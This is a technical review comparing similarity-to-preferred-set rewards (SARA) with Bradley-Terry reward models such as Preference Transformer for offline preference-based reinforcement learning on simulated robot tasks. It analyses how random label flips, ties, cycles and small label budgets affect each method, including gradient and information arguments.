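# Similarity-to-preferred-set rewards and Bradley-Terry reward models under noisy preference labels

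## Rewards learned from labelled trajectories, and how the labels go wrong

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from human judgements of which behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives every action a number, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Such rules are hard to write. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) gives the example of a walking robot, whose designer has to combine speed, energy use and the tilt of the torso into one number. Most people can watch two short clips and say which looks better, and a program can learn a reward from enough of those choices. The usual method fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. A newer method pools the clips people preferred and rewards behaviour for resembling them. Both methods depend on human labels,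 which are sometimes wrong because people misjudge clips, change their minds or run out of time.

Human labellers compared 500 pairs of three-second clips of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to travel as far to the right as possible without wasting energy. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, reversed a random fifth of the labels that expressed a preference, and then trained agents on the result. Scores were on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly expert. Agents whose rewards came from Preference Transformer (PT), a Bradley-Terry reward model, averaged 74.5 with no labels reversed and 49.8 with a fifth reversed. The average fell only from 84.7 to 82.9 for agents whose rewards came from Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), which scores a trajectory by its cosine similarity to a learned representation of the preferred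 clips. This comparison alone can't establish whether scoring by similarity generally loses less when labels are flipped, inconsistent or scarce, or whether the gap is specific to this dataset and these two programs.

### From clips to a policy

Both methods work offline: the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction and no new labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe the standard arrangement as two stages, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. In more detail it runs like this:

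1. Researchers take a dataset of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states (joint angles, speeds) and actions (motor torques), and set aside any reward that came with it.
2. They draw pairs of short segments from the recordings. A person watches each pair and marks the first as better, the second as better, or the two as equal. In the experiments that matter here a segment lasts 100 timesteps, and a dataset has 100 or 500 labelled pairs.
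3. They fit a reward model to those pairs.
4. The fitted model scores every transition in the full dataset, labelled or not, and its scores fill the place of the missing rewards.
5. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the rewritten dataset.

The labels affect the policy only through step 4. A few hundred judgements determine the reward for the entire dataset, so a mistake in the reward model also affects the rewards of recordings that nobody judged.

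For step 5, Rajaram and colleagues follow Kim and colleagues in using Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm by Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine. IQL estimates the long-run value of the recorded actions without evaluating any others. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value.

### The Bradley-Terry reward model

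Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the learned reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$, the model adds up the rewards along each and turns the difference of the sums into a probability:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

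Here $\Delta$ is the first sum minus the second. Nothing else about the two segments enters, a point that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes for scores in general. The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if they preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Training adjusts the reward to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

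$$\mathcal L = -\,\mathbb E\left[(1-y)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\right]$$

Suppose the current reward gives one hopper segment a total of 12 and another a total of 10. Then $\Delta = 2$, and the model's probability that a person prefers the first is 0.88. The loss is $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13, if the label agrees, and about 2.13 if the label has been flipped. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $P - y$, which is $-0.12$ for the correct label and $0.88$ for the flipped one. The flipped label therefore narrows the gap about seven times as strongly as the correct label widens it. In general, a wrong label has a much larger effect on the gap than a right one when the model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently.

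The Bradley-Terry formula allows for labelling mistakes, mostly between options of similar utility. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions under which the formula holds. Each option has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each option's utility and picks the larger total, and the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. The formula then predicts that 12% of labels will be wrong when the true utilities differ by 2, and about 0.25% when they differ by 6. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random affects pairs with either gap equally often, and the standard formula has no term for such errors.

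PT keeps this loss but replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. Kim and colleagues object to earlier reward models' assumptions that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and that people weigh every moment of a clip equally. A viewer remembers that the robot stumbled a second ago, and gives a fall more weight than an ordinary stride. In PT, a transformer, the neural network design behind language models, reads the states and actions in order and produces one summary per step. A further attention layer turns those summaries into rewards and weights. On a maze task with a four-legged robot, the weights spiked where the robot turned towards the goal and where it flipped onto its back. When PT scores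 the full dataset in step 4, it supplies only $\hat r_t$, without the weights.

With human labels this made a large difference. On the hopper recordings from the opening case, Kim and colleagues report an average of 84.5 for PT, against 11.6 for a reward network without memory and 83.1 for IQL with the environment's true reward. PT is therefore a serious baseline, but its results vary. Rajaram and colleagues reran it with the same labels, unflipped, and got 74.5, ten points lower. The two teams used different IQL code and may have summarised their runs differently. This ten-point gap between laboratories is a useful reference for judging later comparisons.

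### The tasks and the score

The experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets for offline reinforcement learning. In two of the environments, hopper and walker2d, a robot only has to move forward. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 motors, and the two-legged walker2d has 17 and 6. Each has two datasets. "Medium-replay" contains everything a half-trained policy did while it was learning, and "medium-expert" is half expert runs and half runs by a partly trained policy. In the third environment, Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has several jobs to do in a kitchen, and the algorithm has to stitch together pieces of different recordings to finish them. The environment has 60 state variables and 9 action dimensions, and its two datasets are called "partial" and "mixed".

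Kim and colleagues labelled the hopper and walker2d pairs themselves, and Gaon An and colleagues supplied the kitchen labels. The two medium-replay datasets have 500 labelled pairs each, and the other four have 100 each.

A policy's result is its normalised return:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A value of 50 means the policy scores halfway between random and expert, and values above 100 do occur. The score in this formula comes from the environment's reward, which for the two walking robots combines forward speed, a penalty for motor effort and a bonus for staying up. The labellers' instructions were slightly different. They also covered distance and energy, but required labellers to mark down a hopper that lands unsteadily, even if it has travelled further. A policy could therefore do exactly what the labellers preferred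 and still lose a few points.

### Four kinds of bad label

The simplest labelling error is a random flip, where the labeller means to choose one clip but marks the other, and the chance of this doesn't depend on what the clips show. Rajaram and colleagues simulate it by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the non-neutral labels. The original human labels may already contain errors, so their 0% condition means no added flips. If a share $e$ of the original labels is wrong and the experimenter reverses a random share $f$, the total share of wrong labels is $e + f - 2ef$. With an original error rate of 10%, reversing 20% of the labels would leave 26% of them wrong.

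Systematic errors come from a repeated cause. For example, a labeller who judges hoppers by distance alone will always choose the clip that went further, even if the hopper lurched. Kim and colleagues describe a simulated labeller that preferred a robot lying on its back near the goal to an upright one further away. Random flips tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias does not. It also violates the assumption, in the derivation by Sun and colleagues, that the biases are independent draws centred on zero. Because the labels don't distinguish a shared bias from a preference, a method that searches for whatever the preferred clips have in common can find the bias too.

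Some judgements do not settle which clip is better. A tie enters the loss above as $y = 0.5$ and pulls the two sums together, though the version of the loss that Yang and colleagues give leaves ties out. Contradictions are harder to handle. A person may rank A over B one day and B over A the next, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, because the three differences in summed reward (A minus B, B minus C and C minus A) add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. Rajaram and colleagues cite psychological work going back to the 1950s against the assumption that human preferences are free of cycles, and they count it as a weakness that the Bradley-Terry model requires a consistent order.

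Having few comparisons harms a reward model even when every label is right. Yang and colleagues write that such models overfit and generalise poorly, and they show this on two walking tasks. Rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss bunched towards the middle of the range and lost the structure of the true reward. An agent guided by the fitted rewards earned much less than one guided by the true rewards. Having few comparisons also makes the other faults worse. A 20% flip rate on a dataset of 100 pairs means at most 20 wrong labels, and the outcome can depend on which ones they are.

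### How often people get it wrong

Whether a 20% flip rate is realistic depends on how often human labellers err. Rajaram and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues for a realistic error rate of 5–38%, and support that range with a 25% rate of disagreement among labellers, citing two other papers. Both figures mean something somewhat different in the papers they come from.

The 5–38% range comes from simulated annotators. Sun and colleagues used existing reward models in place of people to compare language-model responses. Their simulated annotator picks the better of two responses with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\Delta r$ is the gap in quality and $\beta$ sets the annotator's skill. Labels are random when $\beta$ is zero and perfect when it is very large. Six values of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 5% to 38%. Sun and colleagues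 state that this range matches real human annotation, citing earlier papers that include the two Rajaram and colleagues cite for the 25%.

One of those two sources, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), presents a simulator of human feedback for language models. Its 25% is a setting, the share of simulated preferences flipped to imitate the inconsistency of individual annotators. The paper also reports that people agreed with one another on 66% of comparisons, so they disagreed on about a third. The other source, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), also uses 25% as a level of label noise in the training data of language reward models, with a second condition at 35%.

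Labellers' disagreement rate also differs from their error rate. If two labellers each err independently on 15% of pairs, they disagree on about 25%, since they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Read as a disagreement rate, the 25% figure would suggest a flip rate nearer 15%, and the measured third would suggest one above 20%. People can also disagree without either being wrong when two responses are about equally good.

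The form of the noise matters as well as the amount. The simulated annotators of Sun and colleagues mostly mislabel pairs that are hard to tell apart, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Rajaram and colleagues inject flips that are as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones. At the same error rate, these uniform flips are probably harder for a Bradley-Terry reward model to handle, because a wrong label on an obvious pair affects the fit most.

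All of these figures come from text, and none of the works cited for them measures how often two people disagree about a pair of hopper clips. The labels in the robot experiments were also meant to be unusually good. Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves because they expected crowdworkers' feedback to be noisy and thought control tasks need judges who know the domain. Flip rates of 10% and 20% are plausible for less practised labellers, but this extrapolates from people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

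## The case for scoring by similarity to the preferred set

If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model that fits every comparison will fit the wrong ones too. SARA relies less on each comparison. Rajaram and colleagues start from the idea that a set of preferred clips still has a recognisable pattern when some of the clips don't belong there, so they train a network to find what separates the preferred clips, as a group, from the rest.

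### From pairs to one vector

SARA first puts the winner of each comparison into a preferred set and the loser into a non-preferred set, and discards the record of which clip beat which. If a labeller called a pair equal, both clips go into both sets. The two sets don't have to be the same size, so the method also accepts a collection of good clips that nobody compared with anything.

Two small transformers process the sets. The trajectory encoder processes the states and actions of one clip in order and averages its outputs over the timesteps, giving one vector per clip. SARA then splits each set at random into $k$ subsets, with $k=2$ in all the main experiments. The set encoder combines the clip vectors in each subset into one vector of 16 numbers. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the clips, but it uses attention, so each clip's contribution can depend on the others in the subset.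 With $k=2$, this gives four vectors, two for the halves of the preferred set and two for the halves of the non-preferred set. SARA redraws the halves every epoch (one pass through the labelled data), and training lasts 2,000 to 10,000 epochs depending on the dataset.

Training adjusts both encoders so that the two preferred vectors move together, the two non-preferred vectors move together, and the preferred and non-preferred vectors move apart. The objective is the contrastive loss of SimCLR, a method that Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020 for learning representations of images. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposed. Take one subset vector $z$. Call the other vector of its category $z^+$ and the two vectors of the opposite category $z^-_1$ and $z^-_2$.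 The loss for $z$ is

$$\ell(z) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)/\tau}+e^{\cos(z,\,z^-_1)/\tau}+e^{\cos(z,\,z^-_2)/\tau}}$$

and the total is the average over all four vectors. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1.

Training changes the encoder strongly while it confuses the preferred and non-preferred groups, and very little once they are well apart. Suppose the two preferred halves have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and one of them has cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 with the two non-preferred halves. Dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives 9, 2 and 1, so the loss is $-\ln\left(e^9/(e^9+e^2+e^1)\right)$, about 0.001. If the cosines with the non-preferred halves are 0.8 and 0.7 instead, the loss is $-\ln\left(e^9/(e^9+e^8+e^7)\right)$, about 0.41, and a small increase in the cosine between the preferred halves lowers it roughly 270 times as fast.

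The loss has no term for how good any clip is. It requires the groups to be distinguishable, but it doesn't rank the clips within a group.

After training, Rajaram and colleagues freeze both encoders, written together as $\mathcal E$, and feed them the entire preferred set at once. This gives a fixed vector $z_p^*$. The reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = \cos\left(\mathcal E(\sigma_{\le t}),\; z_p^*\right)$$

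where $\sigma_{\le t}$ is the trajectory from its start up to and including step $t$. A single trajectory enters the set encoder as a set with one member. Like PT's reward, this one depends on the history as well as on the current state and action. Unlike PT's, it always stays between $-1$ and 1. The training clips all have 100 steps, while a trajectory early in an episode may have only a few. Rajaram and colleagues tried training on random slices of 10 to 100 steps as well, and the final policies were generally about as good either way.

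An earlier version of the reward also subtracted the similarity to the non-preferred vector, with adjustable weights on the two parts. The weights made little difference on the one dataset where they were varied, and the final version uses the simpler form without the subtraction. IQL then trains the policy on these rewards as it does on PT's.

### Why pooling might blunt wrong labels

In the Bradley-Terry loss, each label acts on the reward gap between two particular clips, and a wrong label on an obvious pair has a strong effect. In SARA, a flipped label swaps two clips between the preferred and non-preferred sets, and the reward doesn't have to reproduce the order given by any single comparison.

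For example, if ties are ignored and 20% of the labels are reversed in the hopper medium-replay dataset, which has 500 labelled pairs, the preferred set has 400 clips that belong in it and 100 that don't. A random half of that set contains about 50 misplaced clips, give or take four or five, so about 80% of the preferred half is correct in every epoch. Likewise, about 80% of each non-preferred half is correct. Although one clip in five has the wrong label, the half that SARA treats as preferred practically always contains more of the real winners. In the datasets with 100 pairs, the halves vary proportionally more, with about 10 misplaced clips in 50, give or take two.

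Suppose the set encoder only averages, and some useful feature, such as a steady landing, averages $+1$ over the true winners and $-1$ over the true losers. Reversing a share $f$ of the labels moves the two averages to $+(1-2f)$ and $-(1-2f)$, which are 0.6 and $-0.6$ at 20%, 0.2 and $-0.2$ at 40%, and both zero at 50%. The direction from one group to the other stays the same until $f$ reaches 50%, and a cosine depends on direction and not on length. On this simplified account, SARA should lose little at a flip rate of 20% and a good deal more as the rate nears 50%. This consensus argument explains why SARA might hold up under random flips, but not why it would hold up better than a Bradley-Terry reward, because a model fitted to several hundred pairs also averages over their labels.

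The sets would overlap even if every label were right. When both clips in a pair are bad, the less bad one goes into the preferred set. If the pairs are drawn at random from the dataset, both clips come from the worse half a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the preferred clips are below the median even with perfect labelling. Flipping 20% of the labels raises that share to 35%. A method that pools clips therefore has to tolerate poor clips in its preferred set even without label noise, and random flips add more. Pooling also means that SARA can't distinguish an excellent clip from one that merely beat a terrible one, a difference the original pairs did record, at least indirectly.

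Rajaram and colleagues consider the reshuffling important because, with a fixed split, the encoders could reduce the loss by memorising which clips were grouped together. When the halves change every epoch, only features that hold across many different groupings keep the loss low. This argument is sound for groupings but not for the labels of individual clips, because reshuffling never moves a mislabelled clip out of the preferred set. An encoder that had memorised each clip's label would get a low loss on every possible split, which is plausible with only 200 to 1,000 clips. The encoders also don't use dropout, a common safeguard against memorising that switches off random parts of a network during training.

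Rajaram and colleagues also propose that attention helps. A mislabelled clip will often look unlike the other clips in its subset, and the set encoder can learn to give it little weight, so that it hardly affects the subset's vector. The same would apply to clips that appear in both sets because of a tie. This is plausible, but they report no attention weights, so it remains a hypothesis. An experimenter who flips labels could easily test it by checking whether the flipped clips get less weight. Any such discounting could improve only $z_p^*$, because a trajectory that SARA is scoring is alone in its set, so the encoder has nothing else to attend to.

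One experiment by Rajaram and colleagues tests sets that overlap heavily. It uses Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target, and assumes a person who always wants the arm to move counterclockwise. All the preferred clips are counterclockwise. The non-preferred clips come from a policy trained on the task reward alone, which takes the shortest route, so they are clockwise for some targets and counterclockwise for others. Many clips are therefore the same in both sets, and the encoder had no information that direction mattered. Rajaram and colleagues found that its similarities still showed where behavior in the two sets matches and where it differs. They then added the similarity reward to the task reward and trained a new policy on a smaller target that the preferred clips didn't include. The policy took the longer counterclockwise route and earned somewhat less task reward as a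 result.

This is decent evidence that the contrastive loss can ignore what the two sets have in common. But the sets overlapped in only one direction. The non-preferred set contained some good behaviour, while the preferred set contained no clockwise clips, and flipped labels would put some there. The paper calls this a toy experiment.

### The map of the embeddings

The most direct evidence of how the encoder treats doubtful labels is a plot by Rajaram and colleagues. They trained the encoder on the human-labelled clips from the hopper medium-replay dataset, leaving out ties and injecting no label flips. They then plotted each clip's vector with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a page so that close neighbours stay close. One copy of the plot is coloured by label and the other by true reward.

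Most preferred clips form one cluster and most non-preferred clips another, with the two set vectors near the middle of their clusters. Some clips lie far from both set vectors. These have low true rewards, although several are labeled "preferred". Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't place poor trajectories near the preferred set just because a person chose them, and they offer this as an explanation of SARA's robustness. They also suggest filtering out clips far from both set vectors before training an imitation policy, but they leave testing this to later work.

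The plot covers one dataset and doesn't test label noise. A low-reward clip labelled "preferred" need not be a mistake, since it may have been the better of two bad clips. The stray points are all unusual, but an ordinary mislabelled clip, such as a decent hop accidentally marked as the loser, wouldn't have to stand out. The clean separation of the two clusters is also ambiguous. The encoder trained on these clips, and winners and losers from random pairs should overlap a lot in quality. An encoder would separate them to some extent whether it had found a real pattern or memorised the labels. Repeating the plot after flipping a known 20% of the labels, with those clips marked, would be much more informative.

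Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) also proved, in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, that one can't infer how strongly the original data cluster from the strength of clustering in a t-SNE plot. For any dataset with clusters, they can construct another that gives exactly the same plot but whose clusters are barely apart, because adding a constant to every squared distance between points leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. Using real single-cell genomics data, they got nearly indistinguishable plots from two datasets with very different gaps between clusters. They also proved that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier as far from the other points as it really is, and found in practice that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster.

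The width of the gap between preferred and non-preferred clips in SARA's plot therefore carries little information. The stray low-reward clips are somewhat better evidence, because the problem Bergam and colleagues found with outliers is that t-SNE hides them. The policy's rewards are cosines in the 16-dimensional space, not distances in the plot. Listing the cosines between $z_p^*$ and the low-reward preferred clips would settle whether those clips are outliers.

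### Earlier rewards for closeness

The idea of rewarding an agent for resembling good behaviour is older than SARA. Much of the earlier work starts from demonstrations, recordings of an expert doing the task, where there are no preference labels to get wrong. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, used optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one collection of points to another at the lowest total cost. They match the states $s_t$ of each unlabelled episode to the states $s^e_{t'}$ of an expert episode. The reward for a state is minus the cost of its match:

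$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of matching two states and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the share of the best matching that links them. Their set-up overlaps considerably with SARA's: the cost is the cosine distance, the benchmark is D4RL, and IQL trains the policy. They report that a single demonstration was enough to match offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards. However, the demonstrations were the episodes with the highest true return in each dataset, so the target was about as clean as possible. *Align Your Intents* (2024) computes the same kind of reward in a learned space instead of on raw states. The approach is now common enough that a survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), devotes a part to it.

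*CLUE* (Liu, Zu and colleagues, 2023) is an even closer forerunner of SARA's fixed vector. It uses a network to compress each state and action into a short code. The reward is $\exp(-c\,\lVert z_e - z(s,a)\rVert^2)$, where $z_e$ is the average code of the expert data and $c$ sets how fast the reward falls with distance. In the first attempt, the expert codes were scattered among the others, so their average represented nothing useful. Liu, Zu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls all the expert codes towards a single point. This works well if every expert clip is good, but the penalty also pulls any bad clip in the expert data towards that point.

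Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, brought closeness to preference labels. Their method, Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO), rests on an assumption about how people choose: a labeller judges how similar each clip is to an imagined ideal trajectory, then picks the more similar one. OPPO learns an encoder and a vector $z^*$ that stands for the ideal. For a preferred clip with embedding $z^+$ and a rejected one with embedding $z^-$, it minimises

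$$\max\left(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert - \lVert z^*-z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\right)$$

so the winner should be closer to $z^*$ than the loser is, by at least a margin $m$. There is no reward at all. The policy takes a vector as an extra input and learns to reproduce the trajectory that the vector describes, and at test time it receives $z^*$.

Kang and colleagues also drew a t-SNE plot, and they tested their vector by running the same policy with $z^*$ and with the embedding of the best trajectory in the dataset. Over nine walking and running datasets, the scores added up to 717.7 with $z^*$ and 581.9 with the best trajectory, so the learned ideal was useful beyond copying the best example. There is less reason to expect this of $z_p^*$, which summarises the preferred clips, including mediocre ones. A policy that moved much better than the typical preferred clip could even earn less similarity reward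 than one that matched it.

*What Matters to You?* uses human preference feedback to align a robot's visual representation with what the person cares about, then uses optimal transport to compute a similarity-based reward from that representation.

SARA differs from this earlier work mainly by learning from groups of clips. OPPO still needs every winner to be closer to the ideal than its own loser, so a flipped label pulls the ideal towards the worse clip. CLUE pulls in each expert clip individually. SARA constrains only the vectors of large random subsets, in which correctly labelled clips can outweigh a mislabelled minority. It also uses ordinary preference labels instead of demonstrations, and it produces a reward for every timestep, whereas OPPO produces only a policy. Rajaram and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their reward formula is new to preference-based learning. The formula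 is a fairly small step from these predecessors, and the new claim about noise rests on training on sets.

The explicit reward works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm and can be added to a known task reward, as in the Reacher experiment. It can also transfer from one robot to another. Rajaram and colleagues duplicated the joint angles, speeds and torques of the one-legged hopper to fill the inputs for a two-legged walker, trained the encoder on hopper preferences, and used it to score the walker2d medium-replay recordings. The resulting policy came within a few points of one that used preferences about the walker itself. They describe the mapping as physically unrealistic, because a good walker doesn't move its legs in step. The result is impressive, though it may also mean that learning from the walker dataset doesn't require a very accurate reward.

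No comparison with OPPO under wrong labels is available to isolate the value of pooling. OPPO was already competitive with PT on clean labels. Using Kim and colleagues' labels for the four hopper and walker2d datasets, Kang and colleagues report a total of 382.2 for OPPO against 334.9 for PT. None of the six questions their experiments address concerns wrong labels, and Rajaram and colleagues cite OPPO but don't include it among their baselines. If OPPO also held up when labels were flipped, closeness to a learned ideal would explain the robustness, and breaking up the pairs would matter less than Rajaram and colleagues suppose.

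### What the authors concede

Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA did well with the original labels except on the hopper medium-expert dataset, where Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) did best. DPPO fits a Bradley-Terry predictor of preferences, then trains a policy from the predictions without an explicit reward. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that DPPO can simply match the expert trajectories when a dataset has plenty of them.

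All the offline comparisons use D4RL datasets. Rajaram and colleagues name language models as a future application, and they have not yet tried SARA in a setting where people keep supplying new preferences while the policy trains. They also write that the cosine reward needs a full theoretical treatment. The Bradley-Terry formula links the difference in summed reward between two clips to the probability that a person prefers one of them, so new labels can be used to check its rewards. SARA has no such link. A cosine of 0.8 means more resemblance to the preferred set than a cosine of 0.6, but SARA provides no way to tell how much more a person would like the higher-scoring behavior, and no reason why summing cosines over an episode should rank whole trajectories as people would.

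## The case for keeping the Bradley-Terry model and correcting for noise

There is a good case that PT's losses under flipped labels come from having few labels and a network flexible enough to memorise them, rather than from pairwise modelling itself, which Rajaram and colleagues blame. Random flips weaken the evidence in a set of comparisons without changing which clip the majority prefers. If this explanation is right, fairly small changes to the training loss can repair much of the damage.

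### What random flips do with unlimited labels

Suppose a share $p$ of labellers would prefer clip A to clip B, and an experimenter then reverses each label with probability $f$. A label in favour of A is now either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that got reversed. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$q = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = (1-2f)\,p + f$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same formula, with a separate flip probability for each pair. Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2f)(p - \tfrac12)$, so as long as $f$ is below one half, $q$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. With enough labels for each pair, the noise therefore doesn't change which response the majority prefers.

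Flipped labels make preferences look weaker than they are. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74 and a preference of 0.99 becomes 0.794. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a probability $q$ into a score gap of $\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)$, so the clean labels would give gaps of 2.20 and 4.60, while the flipped ones give 1.05 and 1.35. No pair can get a gap above $\ln 4$, about 1.39, because $q$ never exceeds 0.8. Nearly even pairs keep about 60% of their gap, and more obvious pairs keep less. An agent trained on such a reward would still learn that falling over is worse than a clumsy stride, but would underestimate the difference.

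The compressed gaps also stop adding up. Suppose clip A's true score is 2 above B's, and B's is 2 above C's, so A's is 4 above C's. After 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. A Bradley-Terry model gives each clip a single score, so its gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.97. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the model is misspecified. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best compromise has gaps of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58, which are the wrong sizes but still rank the clips correctly.

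The model ranks clips correctly despite random label flips if every clip has its own score and labellers compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each clip's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, and random flips change all those totals by the same increasing formula, which preserves their order. The ranking can be wrong if labellers compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose they compare only three pairs, and the true scores put A 4 above C, B 1.8 above D, and D 1.8 above C, so A is 0.4 above B. After 20% of labels are flipped, the learned gaps are 1.32 for A over C and 0.92 for each of the other two pairs. The model therefore places B 1.84 above C and 0.52 above A. Collecting more labels for the same three pairs would not correct this.

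That is a weakness of the uncorrected model, and it matters in offline control, where most labelled clips appear in only one pair and the network infers nearly the whole ranking from similarities between clips. It is unknown how often flipped labels reverse an inferred ranking on the robot datasets. Such reversals are probably a smaller problem than the shortage of labels, because the example needs a long chain of comparisons on one side and a single lopsided comparison on the other.

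*On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward preserving the true ranking is sufficient for policy improvement. It also shows how to treat asymmetric noise, where errors in one direction are more common, as if it were symmetric. A simple example makes this plausible. Suppose labellers err on 30% of pairs when the first clip is better and on 10% when the second is, perhaps because they favour whatever they saw last. If the clips were shown in random order, the better clip came first half the time, so shuffling each pair again after labelling leaves a 20% error rate in both directions.

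### Testing the gradient argument

Rajaram and colleagues give a more specific reason to distrust the Bradley-Terry loss. A flipped label reverses the gradient of the loss and multiplies it by a factor

$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{\sigma(-\Delta)} = e^{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score gap in favour of the clip that is really better and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. They point out that this factor "blows up for large reward differences". The algebra is correct. The sevenfold difference at a gap of 2 becomes a difference of about four hundred times at a gap of 6.

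A ratio can grow because its numerator rises or because its denominator falls, so it helps to look at the two gradients separately. For each unit of score gap they are:

| Score gap | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 403 |

The pull of a flipped label never exceeds 1, and it grows by only 13% as the score gap widens from 2 to 6. Over the same range, the ratio of the flipped label's pull to the correct label's grows by a factor of 55, almost entirely because the correct label's pull shrinks toward zero as the model agrees with it more strongly. So a single flipped label can't change the scores by an arbitrarily large amount, although the phrase "blows up" might suggest that it can.

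The strong pull of flipped labels also helps correct overconfidence. Suppose careful labellers would all agree on many similar pairs, but 20% of the labels are reversed. The correct labels push the reward gap $\Delta$ up with a total force of $0.8\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, and the flipped ones push it down with $0.2\,\sigma(\Delta)$. The two forces balance where $e^{\Delta} = 4$, the same $\ln 4$ limit as before. At that point, the model's confidence matches the 80% rate at which the labels agree. Flipped labels would reverse the ranking of such pairs only if they were the majority.

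SARA's contrastive loss also has a large gradient when groups are confused and a very small one when they are well separated, so the shape of the Bradley-Terry gradient doesn't explain on its own why label noise should hurt PT more than SARA. The remaining argument is that SARA applies its loss to averages over many clips, whereas PT applies its loss to single pairs, and this difference matters most when labels are few.

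### Few labels and flexible networks

The balance at $\ln 4$ depends on the network giving similar gaps to similar pairs. If the network can set each gap separately and has one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in the direction of the label, whether or not the label is correct. A transformer trained for many passes over 100 pairs has nearly that freedom. It can first learn what good hopping looks like, then lower its loss further by memorizing the clips that contradict the pattern. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research finding that deep networks learn general patterns before they fit the noise. Rajaram and colleagues cite Mohammad Azar and colleagues for the related finding that Bradley-Terry rewards can overfit the rankings in their training pairs. More data or a better stopping rule can reduce overfitting, so this objection gives no reason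 to think that pairs are the wrong kind of data.

Flips also reduce the information in the labels. For a nearly even pair, a label reversed with probability $f$ carries $(1-2f)^2$ times the statistical information of a clean one, which is 64% at a flip rate of 10%, 36% at 20% and 4% at 40%. At a flip rate of 20%, the 500 labels of the hopper medium-replay dataset carry about as much information as 180 clean ones, and at 40%, a dataset of 100 labels carries about as much as four. Clear pairs lose even more. With a true gap of 2, a flip rate of 20% leaves only 19% of the information. SARA trains on the same labels, so it can't recover this information either. If it does better, it must use the remaining information better or rely on assumptions that happen to suit the task.

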